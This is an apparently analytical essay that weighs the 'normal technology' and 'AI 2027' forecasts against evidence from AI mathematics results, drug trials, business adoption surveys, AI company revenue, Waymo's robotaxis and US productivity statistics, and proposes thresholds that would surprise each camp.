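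A defender of the expectation could point to the word "independently". People chose the problems, and OpenAI published its prompts for only ten of the proofs, so outsiders can't tell how much guidance the other prompts contained. The step towards the Riemann hypothesis did not come from the standard procedure, and the full proof came from a person working with AI. A weaker defence is that mathematics is not a science. This fits the wording, but the expectation was meant to describe how capable AI would be, and research mathematics is a hard test of that.

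Choosing a problem is a large part of research. In mid-2026, Lauren Williams of Harvard told The Washington Post that a geologist could ask for the average colour of a rock on Earth, but that the question probably wouldn't be interesting. The newspaper reported that AI had not yet mastered choosing fruitful questions. The October results don't show that it has, because OpenAI supplied the questions.

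These AI results show more than mechanical search. The mathematician Roman Sauer, quoted in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), recognised one of his own favourite techniques in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that he thought could hardly be less related. He called the solutions "deeply creative". Leech and colleagues are less impressed by the originality of the step towards the Riemann hypothesis. The paper presenting that step describes its contribution partly as making two existing methods compatible. Human mathematicians also make many of their discoveries by applying a known method in a new area.

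AI can therefore now find the answer, and often the method, without help, though people still supply most of the questions. This is a large part of what the joint statement ruled out, and it should change the views of Narayanan and Kapoor more than those of the *AI 2027* team, which had only barely agreed with the statement's expectation.

AI's new results in mathematics should lead normal-technology forecasters to reconsider how many tasks AI could do far better than people. "AI as Normal Technology" counted chess among the few real tasks of this kind. Proving theorems now looks like another, and it is more useful than chess. If people were that far from the best possible performance in a subject they had studied for thousands of years, they may also be far from it in other subjects that depend on long chains of reasoning.

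The results give Narayanan and Kapoor much less reason to change their view of how fast the economy will change. They can point out that these theorems have so far changed little outside mathematics. One of the October papers, listed in *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), gives a faster method for the Fourier transform, which engineers widely use to break a signal into its frequencies. But the theoretical speedup is tiny. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson does not expect anyone to use the method soon, and in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) he knew of no direct practical use for any of the results.

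### More results and less understanding

Aaronson expects practical uses to follow once mathematicians understand the new ideas. Critics of the AI companies doubt that this understanding will come by itself. If it does not, the number of solved problems could rise sharply while mathematics as a whole gains much less.

Kapoor and Narayanan made a general version of this argument in *Could AI slow science?* (2025). They observe that scientists publish more and more papers, yet science does not seem to progress any faster. If the bottleneck is how quickly scientists can absorb ideas and build on them, a tool that produces more papers adds to the backlog without speeding up progress, just as adding lanes to a road does not get more cars through a tollbooth.

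They also worry that AI can make a bad theory last longer. Astronomers who believed that the planets circled the Earth could always improve their predictions by adding more small circles to the model, so they had little reason to abandon it. Scientists who use AI to make accurate predictions might likewise put off looking for a better explanation. The tollbooth worry applies directly to mathematics, but this second one applies less because a proof stays valid whatever theory comes later.

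Twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, made a similar complaint on 11 September 2026, in a declaration published in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026). They acknowledged that AI could now solve major problems, but objected that AI companies treat solved problems as a benchmark, whereas mathematicians value a solution mainly as a sign that someone has understood something new. A company that optimises for solving problems can produce solutions without that new understanding.

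第一财经's *25位菲尔兹奖得主联合警告* (2026), a Chinese news report on the declaration, describes how the medallists think understanding normally spreads. Mathematicians present a proof, discuss it and simplify it until it is easy enough for a graduate or even undergraduate textbook. Supervisors also give students problems to teach them how to do research, which is often more important than the answer. Hurried announcements of AI solutions leave little time for either process, and the medallists fear that mass-produced verdicts of true or false will destroy the conditions in which new ideas develop.

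Submissions to STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, have roughly doubled. The two previous editions each drew about 800, and the public list for the 2027 edition showed 1,665 in November 2026, even though the organisers had limited each author to five. In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), the programme committee says it introduced the new rules because AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Every submission now needs a video in which an author explains the work.

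The doubling at STOC has doubled the work of judging papers. Unless reviewers also become faster, perhaps by using AI themselves, they will have half as much time for each paper. The doubling does not show that computer scientists made twice as many discoveries, or that the extra papers are poor.

There is also evidence that mathematicians' understanding can keep up with AI results. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a geometry conjecture that Erdős posed in 1946. Within a week, human researchers had adapted its main technique to disprove another major conjecture, according to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings*. Leech and colleagues note that other researchers have also built on the October step towards the Riemann hypothesis. But these are among the most prominent AI results, and mathematicians may never study the other several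 hundred as closely.

Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, thinks the medallists' objections will become less convincing over time. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), he argues that standards of understanding have always changed. Mathematicians already accept proofs that rely on computers, as well as the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof runs to thousands of pages and is more than any one person can fully absorb. A whole community may have to interpret an AI proof, as it has had to with some human proofs.

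The forecasts disagree about whether humans have to do the understanding. Aaronson mentions in passing the alternative of letting AI models understand and apply the ideas too. If models can take an idea from one AI proof and use it elsewhere, people no longer limit the process, much as *AI 2027* predicts, but they still do if only they can tell which of the new ideas matter.

One test would be to count how many of the October results other papers have used in a proof by the end of 2027, and to record whether people or AI had the idea of using them. Citations alone would not be enough, because a list of recent AI results is easy to cite. If fewer than one in ten had been used, the medallists' fears would look justified. If AI had found most of the uses, the tollbooth argument would look weak, at least in mathematics.

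### Why mathematics may not generalise

Mathematical research needs no laboratory, patients or regulatory approval. A computer can check a formal proof, so a model can make thousands of attempts and keep only the proofs that pass. Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow progress mostly for reasons that involve contact with the outside world. Fast progress in mathematics is therefore weak evidence against those reasons, and progress in sciences that depend on experiments is a better test.

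Drug development shows the contrast most clearly. Suppose, in round numbers, that finding a promising molecule takes five years and testing it on people takes eight. If AI made the search ten times faster, the total would fall from 13 years to 8.5, so development would be only about 1.5 times as fast.

The number of drugs approved each year could still rise even if each project took as long as it does now. If better design raised the share of drugs entering human trials that win approval from one in ten to one in five, approvals would double, but the extra drugs would begin to arrive about eight years later. Drugs that AI designed in 2026 would mostly reach patients in the 2030s under either forecast, unless something also shortened the trials.

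Early trial results suggest that AI helps more with finding safe drugs than with finding effective ones. *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (Jayatunga et al., 2024) examined AI-discovered molecules that had finished trials by the end of 2023. Of the 24 that completed phase I, which mainly tests safety, 21 succeeded, well above the usual industry rate. Of the ten that completed phase II, which tests whether a drug seems to work, four succeeded, which is about normal.

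One explanation is that AI was good at designing molecules that the body tolerates, but no better than people at working out which biological process a drug should target. Ten drugs are too few to be sure, since the true success rate could be anywhere from about 12% to 74%. The molecules also came from software much older than the models that solved the mathematics problems. The figures are most useful as a baseline. If drugs designed by newer models succeed in phase II far more often, AI will have improved the step at which most drugs fail.

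Patent records do not show how many inventions began with AI. A US appeals court ruled in *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022) that only a human being can be an inventor under American patent law, so an applicant has to name a person even if AI supplied much of the idea. Counts of "AI patents" usually measure inventions that contain AI, such as a new recommendation system, rather than inventions that began with AI.

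Publication data cover more fields, but they mostly measure AI use rather than discoveries. *Mapping the Increasing Use of LLMs in Scientific Papers* (Liang et al., 2024) estimated, from traces that language models leave in prose, that by February 2024 AI had altered up to 17.5% of sentences in computer science papers, but no more than 6.3% in mathematics papers and the *Nature* journals. Mathematics was among the fields where researchers used AI least for writing, yet only two years later AI had greatly changed its list of open problems. A field's use of AI in writing seems to be a poor guide to where AI will make discoveries.

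A much larger study supports part of Kapoor and Narayanan's argument. *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not, but the range of topics studied narrowed by nearly 5% as AI spread. Ambitious scientists may adopt AI sooner, so AI may not have caused all of the difference in output. This less easily explains the narrowing, which fits the idea that researchers gather around topics with plenty of data for AI to use. Most of this research used older and more specialised AI, which could not have chosen a new topic by itself.

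### A threshold for drug approvals

A good threshold in an experimental science should measure the total rate of progress without trying to determine how much is due to AI. One candidate is that, by the end of 2030, the US Food and Drug Administration will have fully approved at least ten new non-cancer drugs whose first human trial began in 2027 or later. The agency publishes its approvals, and trial registries and company filings usually give the trials' start dates.

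A few drugs for infections and rare diseases have moved that quickly before, so the threshold is ten rather than one. Cancer drugs don't count because regulators already approve some of them on early evidence. To reach ten, developers and regulators would have to find a much faster way to show that drugs are safe and effective. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that better AI alone can speed up that step, while *AI 2027* predicts that superintelligence will.

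Neither camp has given a probability for ten such approvals. Suppose it were 20% under the transformative-AI forecast and 1% under the normal-technology forecast. The approvals would then have a likelihood ratio of 20, enough to raise a reader's belief in the transformative-AI forecast from 50% to 95%. Without them, that belief would fall only to about 45%, because even most people who expect superintelligence soon would not be sure that it would change medicine by 2030.

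Chemistry and materials science could provide evidence sooner. Their experiments often take days or weeks, and a new compound usually needs no regulator's permission before someone can measure its properties, so these fields can show whether laboratory work alone is enough to slow AI down. However, they lack a widely accepted list of open problems like those in mathematics. Without one, a company could announce thousands of new materials and nobody could tell whether the field had advanced. Chemists could draw up such a list now, specifying the property each new material must have and the laboratory that will check it.

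## How fast people and firms take up AI

AI can change the economy only as far as people and firms use it. Adoption intensity, the share of work that people do with AI, is a better test of the two forecasts than the share of firms or workers using AI, which news reports quote most often. Both forecasts predict that the share of users will rise, so it hardly separates them, and a firm counts as a user whether one clerk drafts emails with a chatbot or AI agents run its whole customer service. The transformative-AI forecast is that AI will take over most of the work in at least some firms within a few years, whereas the normal-technology forecast is that most users will rely on it for a small part of their work for much longer.

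Suppose an economy has 1,000 workers. One firm employs 505 of them, and 99 other firms employ five each. The large firm and 19 of the small ones use AI. Half of the workers at those 20 firms use it themselves, for a tenth of their working hours.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Firms that use AI | 20% |
| Workers whose employer uses AI | 60% |
| Workers who use AI | 30% |
| Working hours in which people use AI | 3% |

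A journalist could truthfully report any of the first three as the adoption rate, but only the last is a measure of intensity.

### The S-curve

New technologies usually spread slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as the last users join. The standard description is the logistic curve, or S-curve:

share = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(t − t0)))

Here t is the time in years, t0 is the time when half of all possible users have adopted the technology, and k sets the speed. Rearranging the formula gives ln(share / (1 − share)) = k(t − t0), so the logarithm of the odds rises in a straight line with slope k. As the share grows from 10% to 90%, the odds rise from 1 to 9 to 9 to 1. Their logarithm therefore rises by 2 × ln 9, or about 4.4, which takes about 4.4/k years.

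American factories adopted electric power slowly. They began to switch in the 1890s, electricity overtook steam around 1920, and the transition was complete only in the 1940s, according to Rinehart's (2026) testimony for the US Senate's banking committee. If electricity's share was 50% in 1920 and 90% in 1940, k was 0.11 and the rise from 10% to 90% took 40 years. With a k of 1.5, the same rise would take three years.

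AI use among US firms lies between the two. In the Census Bureau's business survey, the share of firms using AI rose from 17.3% in mid-November 2025 to 25.0% a year later, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. That gives a k of about 0.5. In an earlier series, based on a narrower question, the share rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10% in late 2025, according to Tabarrok (2026), *AI and Employment*, which gives about the same k.

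The table shows when US firms would reach 50% and 90% if they started from 25% in November 2026 and followed each curve.

| k | Time from 10% to 90% | Half of firms use AI | 90% of firms use AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.11 (electricity in factories) | 40 years | Late 2036 | Late 2056 |
| 0.5 (US firms since 2023) | 9 years | Early 2029 | Mid-2033 |
| 1.5 (fast case) | 3 years | Mid-2027 | Early 2029 |

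These dates are based on the assumption that every firm will eventually use AI. The final share is hard to estimate from data on the lower part of an S-curve. If only 60% of firms ever use AI, the same survey results fit a curve that levels off in the early 2030s.

A k of 0.5 should be compatible with both forecasts, because Narayanan and Kapoor expect the slow part to be reorganising work after a firm has started using AI, and the AI Futures Project's argument does not depend on how fast the average firm takes up AI.

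### Why the surveys disagree

Recent AI adoption rates range from 18% to nearly 90%. The Federal Reserve note *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares three US surveys: the Census Bureau's survey of businesses, the Real-Time Population Survey of workers, and the Atlanta Fed's Survey of Business Uncertainty, which covers executives. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero et al., 2026) reports a survey of executives in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) describes a worldwide survey by the consultancy McKinsey.

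Payment records are an alternative to surveys for measuring AI adoption. Ramp, a corporate card provider, counts how many of its customers pay for AI. Its lead economist publishes the results monthly, most recently in Kharazian (2026), *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*.

| Source | Sample | What counts as adoption | Date | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau | US employers, about 20,000 responses per round | Use in any business function in the last two weeks | To 1 November 2026 | 25.0% of firms |
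| Real-Time Population Survey | 5,000 to 6,000 US adults aged 18 to 64 | Yes to "Do you use Generative AI for your job?" | November 2025 | 41% of workers |
| Survey of Business Uncertainty | 1,032 US executives | Use of any of seven kinds of AI, including robotics | November 2025 | 78% of workers are at such firms |
| Yotzov and colleagues | Nearly 6,000 executives in four countries | Active use by the firm | Published February 2026 | 69% of firms |
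| McKinsey | 1,719 respondents in 97 countries | Regular use in at least one business function | May to June 2026 | Nearly 90% of respondents' organisations |
| Ramp | More than 85,000 US businesses | A payment for AI that month | October 2026 | 56.8% of customers |

Part of the difference comes from firm size. Only 0.9% of US firms have 250 or more employees, but those firms employ 56% of workers, so a survey that counts firms mostly measures small ones. Large firms are also more likely to use AI. In *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, Willison (2026) calculated from Census data that by October 2026, 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees used AI, compared with 21.1% of those with five to nine.

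Allen thinks such differences in sampling are probably the biggest single reason the surveys disagree. Even so, they may explain less than half of the gap. The Culled Criterion's *Census Data Show AI Spreading Inside Firms Before It Shows in Layoffs* reports that weighting firms by number of employees raised the adoption rate from 18% to 32% in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026), a paper based on the Census survey. The Atlanta survey's 78% is weighted the same way, so something else must account for the rest of the gap.

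Question wording is one possible explanation for the gap between the surveys. Until November 2025 the Census Bureau asked only about AI used "in producing goods or services". When it changed this to "any of its business functions", the share of firms reporting AI use rose from about 10% to about 17%. The Atlanta survey defines adoption more loosely, so a firm that uses machine learning to process data but has no chatbot counts as an adopter. When Allen counted only language models, the figure fell from 78% to 54%. Executives may also feel pressure to tell interviewers that their firms use AI.

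The Census question changed again in October 2026, when an executive order required the Bureau to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". The change seems to have confused few respondents, since the rate was 24.6% in the last round before it and 24.2% and 25.0% in the next two.

*Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026), a FRED Blog post from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, uses Ramp's data to state that more than half of all businesses paid for AI in September. But the Census Bureau found that fewer than a quarter of firms had used AI at all, paid or free. Companies that manage their spending through Ramp, a financial-technology firm, are evidently keener on new software than the average business. Ramp's figures are therefore better for tracking changes among such companies than for estimating the national rate.

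### How much AI the users use

Survey results differ less on how much people and firms use AI than on how many use it. Carollo, Crane and colleagues conclude in a Federal Reserve staff paper, *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (2026), that AI use is growing rapidly but that most firms use it little or not at all. More than two thirds of the executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues used AI regularly, but average use was only 1.5 hours a week. In November 2025, 41% of US workers used generative AI for their jobs, but only 12% had used it every day in the previous week.

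The pattern also holds within occupations. St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) reports that in more than 80% of occupations, at least a fifth of workers use AI. But the tasks for which at least half of workers use it make up less than 3% of all job tasks. In the paper behind that column, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) note that people who do very similar work differ widely in whether they use AI. Many non-users probably could use AI for their work, since others already use it for very similar work. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's emphasis on adoption, but it also means use could rise quickly without further progress in AI.

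The best ready-made test is the share of working hours in which people use generative AI. In Karger and colleagues' rapid scenario, economists forecast that this share will reach 24.2% in 2030. Rising that far from 3.4% would require a k of about 0.44, which is demanding but not unprecedented, since AI is now spreading slightly faster than that among US firms. The Real-Time Population Survey publishes the share every quarter, and FRED Blog reports that it has been rising steadily.

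Payment data show that a small group of firms uses AI far more than the rest. In October 2026, the median firm in Ramp's data spent $16.32 per employee a month on AI. The top tenth spent $801, and the top 1% spent $10,200, or about $122,000 a year. PYMNTS's *Corporate America’s Top 1% Spend $7,400 Per Employee on AI* (2026) puts the top 1%'s July spending at $7,400, so it rose by 38% in three months.

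According to Kharazian, this top 1% accounts for 80% of the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic receive from businesses in the data, and consists largely of venture-backed companies in technology, finance and technical services. The AI Futures Project can cite these companies in support of its view, while Narayanan and Kapoor can cite the much lower spending of the other 99%.

Whether the median firm catches up with the heaviest spenders is more informative. Its AI spending grew by 6% in October, a rate that would double it every year. At that rate, it would reach the top tenth's current spending in about five and a half years and the top 1%'s in about nine. One month is too short for a reliable estimate, but the same calculation with a full year of data would be a good measure of diffusion. If the median firm spent more than $800 per employee a month by the end of 2028, Narayanan and Kapoor's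 expectation of slow diffusion would look wrong for ordinary offices.

### AI company revenue

AI companies' revenue also measures how heavily people use AI, because heavy users pay more than occasional ones. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd prefers revenue to any benchmark because it is the hardest measure to game.

*AI 2027* predicted that OpenAI's annualised revenue (its latest monthly revenue multiplied by twelve) would be $18 billion at the end of 2025. The actual figure was about $20 billion, according to Lifland and Kokotajlo. They also cite a survey in which other forecasters predicted about half of the leading AI companies' actual combined revenue.

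Growth then accelerated. Todd calculates that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. Some of this acceleration came from Anthropic's rising share of the total, because Anthropic had been growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI three- to fourfold. Todd thought Anthropic might slow down once it could no longer take customers from OpenAI.

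By autumn, Ramp's data suggested a sharp slowdown. Its customers' spending on AI rose by only 1.65% in October, equivalent to 22% a year. Spending on tokens, the units of text by which AI companies charge, rose by 2.1% at OpenAI and 0.5% at Anthropic. But the average price of a token fell by 21% in a month, which implies that these firms used nearly 30% more tokens. A slowdown in revenue alone is therefore poor evidence that firms are losing interest, because revenue can stop growing while use rises quickly. Ramp's customers are also only part of the market, which includes consumers and businesses abroad.

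The next table starts from OpenAI's $20 billion at the end of 2025 and compares three growth rates. The middle rate is close to OpenAI's past growth rate, and the highest is the industry's rate in 2025. For simplicity, the calculation holds US output constant at about $32 trillion a year.

| Growth per year | Revenue at end of 2028 | Share of US output | Revenue at end of 2029 | Share of US output |
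|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | $68 billion | 0.2% | $101 billion | 0.3% |
| 3.5-fold | $860 billion | 2.7% | $3.0 trillion | 9% |
| 4.7-fold | $2.1 trillion | 6.5% | $9.8 trillion | 30% |

If OpenAI's revenue kept growing at its early-2026 rate of 8-fold a year, it would exceed total US output before the end of 2029, so that rate cannot last. Comparing revenue with output gives only a sense of scale, because OpenAI sells to the whole world and output statistics count only the value a company adds, after subtracting what it pays suppliers for things such as computing power.

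Still, the table shows how soon the forecasts must diverge. OpenAI's revenue can grow 3.5-fold a year through 2029, to $3 trillion, only if customers start paying for AI with money they now spend on wages and other large costs, because software budgets are far too small. Narayanan and Kapoor should be surprised if one AI company earns as much as 3% of US output by the end of 2028. The AI Futures Project should be surprised if the leading companies' combined revenue grows less than 1.5-fold in both 2027 and 2028, since revenue is one of three measures that Lifland and colleagues used in August 2026 to predict when AI would automate coding. They could explain slow growth by saying that AI companies were keeping their best models and most of their chips for research, but that would imply rapid progress inside the companies, which METR or another outside group could look for.

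### Driverless cars

Software companies can buy more AI whenever they like, but driverless cars show how adoption works when a mistake can kill someone. In 2015 the Google project that became Waymo demonstrated its technology by sending a passenger through Austin, Texas, with no one else in the car. Waymo opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix five years later, in 2020. It took another five years to begin offering passengers freeway trips in California, in November 2025.

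Waymo now gives more than half a million rides a week (Sataua 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, Fortune). According to data from California's regulator, it gave about 357,000 rides a week in the state in September 2026, 50% more than a year earlier (Hubbard 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). That is roughly one ride a week for every 109 of California's 39 million or so residents. If growth continued at 50% a year, rides would increase tenfold by mid-2032.

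Waymo's cars seem to be safer than human drivers. The company reports 82% fewer injury crashes over 270 million miles. An independent study found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

California's Department of Motor Vehicles still barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November 2026, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". On 5 November, three of the cars had driven into a closed construction zone on a freeway south of San Francisco. In another incident, a car had tried to get around highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. Waymo said that nobody had been hurt and there had been no collisions. After the ban, it paused driverless freeway rides in all its markets. It had also paused them in May after similar incidents, and had brought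 them back gradually from late July.

The ban fits Narayanan and Kapoor's account closely. Waymo's average record is excellent, but the regulator decides what to allow based on rare situations, many of which the company can learn about only by driving. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Fortune that robotaxis would have to be "magnitudes safer" than people to expand. Waymo also still relies on remote staff, who assisted a stopped car about four times per 100 rides in California in the third quarter.

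But regulation has slowed Waymo less than the headlines suggest. Ridership fell by about 9% in July and August, around the end of the first freeway pause, then reached a record in September. The state also approved an expansion from five counties to 18 in August. Although Waymo's technology works, regulators and rare errors have limited its growth to around 50% a year, which is slower than usual for software but faster than usual for transport.

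A tenfold rise in driverless rides in California by the end of 2028 would be hard to reconcile with the normal-technology account. Continued growth of 50% would be only weak evidence against the transformative-AI forecast, unless superhuman AI researchers had already existed for a year or two. The AI Futures Project expects that by then, better AI would have learned to handle construction zones with far less practice.

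### Electricity, the internet and AI that installs itself

Narayanan and Kapoor's comparison of AI with electricity is more about how intensively firms use a technology than when they first adopt it. Early adopters in manufacturing often replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor and left the shafts and belts in place. The larger change came when owners rebuilt their factories around small motors on individual machines. Rinehart quotes the economic historian Paul David, who called the spread of the electric factory "long-delayed and far from automatic". A firm that gives its staff a chatbot but keeps its old procedures is at a similar stage to the factories that replaced only the steam engine.

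The internet and the personal computer are less favourable comparisons for the normal-technology forecast. Bick, Blandin and Deming found that about 40% of American adults under 65 used generative AI within two years of ChatGPT's launch, a faster start than either earlier technology had. Quoted in VentureBeat's *Generative AI adoption surpasses early PC and internet usage, study finds*, they say the lead over the PC came from use at home, probably because AI is cheaper and more portable. People already owned the phones and computers they needed.

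People who expect fast diffusion add that AI can help install itself. An AI agent can write the software that connects it to a firm's records, draft new procedures and answer employees' questions about them. As agents improve, each new firm should need less time and fewer specialists to adopt them. If this works well, it would undermine historical comparisons with electricity, because an electric motor could not redesign a factory.

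So far, the share of firms using AI gives little evidence that AI is making its own adoption easier. If it were, k should have risen as models improved, but k has stayed at about 0.5 since 2023. This is only moderate evidence against the idea, because a firm needs hardly any help to start using a chatbot. Changes within firms are better evidence. Customer service and support teams' share of the AI spending that Ramp could assign to a department rose from 0.8% in June 2026 to 13.3% in October, so one kind of work can change quickly once the tools suit it. Engineering still accounted for 72%.

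AI cannot easily authorize its own use in a firm. Someone there has to give an agent access to customers' records, accept liability for its errors and decide which employees will stop doing the work. A better model can make those decisions easier to justify, but Narayanan and Kapoor expect them to keep taking as long as the meetings and contract negotiations they require.

### Levels of autonomous use that would be surprising

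The clearest form of intensive use is autonomous use, in which AI does a piece of work and acts on the result without a person approving that case. Few organisations publish how much of their AI use is autonomous, but the days on which they use AI can indicate it, because agents can work through weekends, when most employees are off. If firms used AI equally every day, Sunday would account for 14.3% of the week's tokens. *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data* (Stevens, 2026) found that Sunday's share among Ramp's customers fell from 9.8% in the last quarter of 2025 to 6.3% in the third quarter of 2026, about the same as Sunday's 6.5% share of their card transactions.

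Suppose a fraction a of AI use runs evenly through the week and the rest follows the pattern of card transactions. Then

Sunday share = 14.3% × a + 6.5% × (1 − a)

A Sunday share of 6.3% implies that almost no AI use runs around the clock. The earlier share of 9.8% would imply that about 42% does. Firms are unlikely to have switched off that many agents in under a year, so the fall more likely reflects a change in who was using AI, such as fewer enthusiasts working at weekends. The measure also misses agents that work only when people do, such as one that answers customers during office hours, so it is better at detecting a large rise in autonomous use than at proving there is none.

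Neither camp has stated what level of autonomous use would surprise it. The following thresholds are judgements based on their other forecasts.

- **Office work in general, third quarter of 2028.** A Sunday share above 12% in Ramp's data would imply that about 70% of AI use ran around the clock, which should surprise Narayanan and Kapoor. A share below 8%, or less than 20% around the clock, should surprise the AI Futures Project.
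- **Software, end of 2028.** Narayanan and Kapoor should be surprised if most large software companies put the majority of their code changes into use without a person's approval. The AI Futures Project should be surprised if the figure is below a tenth, since in November 2026 its forecasters expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless companies deliberately slowed down.
- **Hospitals, insurers and courts, end of 2030.** Narayanan and Kapoor should be surprised if AI alone settles a quarter of diagnoses, disputed insurance claims or bail decisions in the United States. A figure near zero should surprise the AI Futures Project only if superintelligence has existed for at least two years, because the team expects AI companies to use it to remove such obstacles.

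Only the first of these has a regular source of data. Software companies already keep the necessary records, because their systems log who approved each change. Hospitals and insurers would need to record whether a person reviewed a decision or just clicked to accept it, since a doctor who approves 200 AI diagnoses an hour is leaving the decisions to the AI.

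## Productivity statistics

Wider use of AI raises living standards only if people produce more per hour worked, and official productivity statistics are the usual measure of this. So far the figures fit both forecasts. In the third quarter of 2026, US labour productivity was 2.4% higher than a year earlier, close to its average growth rate since 1947. A narrower measure of technological progress fell slightly in the year to June.

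### What the statistics measure

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics calculates official labour productivity by dividing an index of real (inflation-adjusted) output by an index of hours worked (*Productivity and Costs*, 2026). For total factor productivity (TFP), it divides output by a combined index of labour and capital, and allows for changes in the make-up of the workforce (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2026).

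Even TFP can rise without better technology. On a busy evening, a restaurant serves more meals with the same cooks and ovens because the cooks work harder and the ovens are rarely idle. The San Francisco Fed's *Total Factor Productivity* therefore includes a second series that removes the effect of changes in utilisation, meaning how hard people work and how many hours a week firms run their machines.

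Suppose a firm's output rises by 4% while hours stay the same and capital grows by 3%. Labour productivity rises by 4%. If capital accounts for a third of costs, combined inputs rise by 1%, so TFP rises by about 3%. If 2 points of the extra output came from staff working harder to meet a rush of orders, utilisation-adjusted TFP rises by only about 1%.

Economists infer effort mainly from how many hours each employee works, because nobody can observe it across a whole economy. When they adjust productivity figures for effort, they could remove a real gain by mistake. For example, if AI made projects so worthwhile that staff worked longer hours, the adjustment would treat part of the gain as extra effort.

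### Gains that the statistics miss or exaggerate

A RAND analysis gives three main reasons why a new technology may barely affect measured productivity. Statisticians struggle to measure quality improvements, the output of services, and intangible capital such as staff training and business procedures.

Productivity statistics can miss improvements in software quality. Suppose a company pays $100 a month for a program, and a year later the same price buys one that does twice as much. Statisticians will record the improvement only if they treat the price as having halved. Carollo and colleagues report that US software prices have risen, perhaps partly because programs now include AI features. If customers are paying more for better software, the statistics are recording some growth as inflation.

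Software that a firm writes for itself has no market price, so statisticians value it by what it cost to make. If AI lets the firm write the same program with half the staff, its recorded value also halves, so the statistics don't show the gain. Free services cause a similar problem. Someone who replaces a $200 tax adviser with a free chatbot has the same tax return and $200 more to spend, but recorded output falls by $200. The adviser's hours also drop out of the statistics, so measured productivity may hardly change.

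Errors in counting workers can exaggerate productivity growth. The Productivity Institute's *Q1 2026* explains that many US businesses include unauthorised immigrants in the headcounts they report to the Bureau, but leave them out of their unemployment insurance reports, which require names and Social Security numbers. Statisticians later use the insurance records to correct the headcounts, and may therefore remove people who were working. If this error has grown, hours have risen faster than the statistics show, and productivity has risen more slowly.

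Revisions can also change growth estimates substantially within weeks. The Bureau of Labor Statistics first estimated that productivity grew at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026, then raised this to 4.9%. For the last quarter of 2025, it initially reported 2.8%, but by May the figure was 1.8%, according to *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution* (Frey, 2026). Growth over a full year is steadier but still uncertain. The Productivity Institute gave 1.9% for the year to the third quarter of 2025 when the first estimate came out. By March 2026, the figure in the Bureau's *Nonfarm Business Sector* series was 2.4%, a difference of half a point, which is large when the gain in question may be a point or less.

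### The latest US figures

Productivity rose by 1.2% in the third quarter of 2026, an annualized rate of 4.9%, which was the highest since 2020. Since the end of 2019 it has grown by 2.3% a year, compared with 1.5% from 2007 to 2019.

*Productivity-Driven Growth Confronts Elevated Inflation* (Li 2026) uses the San Francisco Fed's data for the business sector to separate this growth into its sources. The table gives average annual growth. The last column averages the four quarterly rates from the same data.

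| Measure | 1996–2004 | 2005–2022 | Early 2023 to mid-2026 | Year to mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour productivity | 3.3% | 1.5% | 2.5% | 2.0% |
| Utilisation-adjusted TFP | 2.0% | 0.5% | 0.7% | −0.4% |

Labour productivity growth has clearly picked up since 2022, but utilisation-adjusted total factor productivity growth has hardly changed. Li found that extra capital and higher utilisation accounted for 1.3 of the 2.5 percentage points of labour productivity growth, nearly double their earlier contribution. In the internet boom around 2000, by contrast, better technology accounted for most of the growth.

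A few quarters of data can change these averages noticeably. *Monetary Policy during Technological Transformation* (Faria-e-Castro and Ozkan, 2026) uses the same source but reports higher growth since early 2023, at 2.85% for labour productivity and 1.16% for adjusted TFP. Its figures probably stop at the end of 2025. If so, adding the first two quarters of 2026, when adjusted TFP fell at annual rates of more than 2%, would lower the averages to 2.5% and 0.7%, the same as Li's. The TFP data do not yet include the strong third quarter, so the next update may show higher growth.

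The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026) uses a statistical model to estimate whether the United States has entered a lasting period of high productivity growth. With data to the end of 2025, it puts the probability at 57% based on labour productivity and 21% based on adjusted TFP. The model also produced mixed signals when given data only up to 1997, although the internet boom had begun by then. This is a good reason not to dismiss a boom early, but it is only one case, and it doesn't show how often similar signals have appeared without a boom following.

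### Whether AI caused the pickup

Carollo and colleagues at the Federal Reserve Board conclude that AI's effect on aggregate productivity has been small so far. They think the recent pickup mostly reflects factors that were present before generative AI spread.

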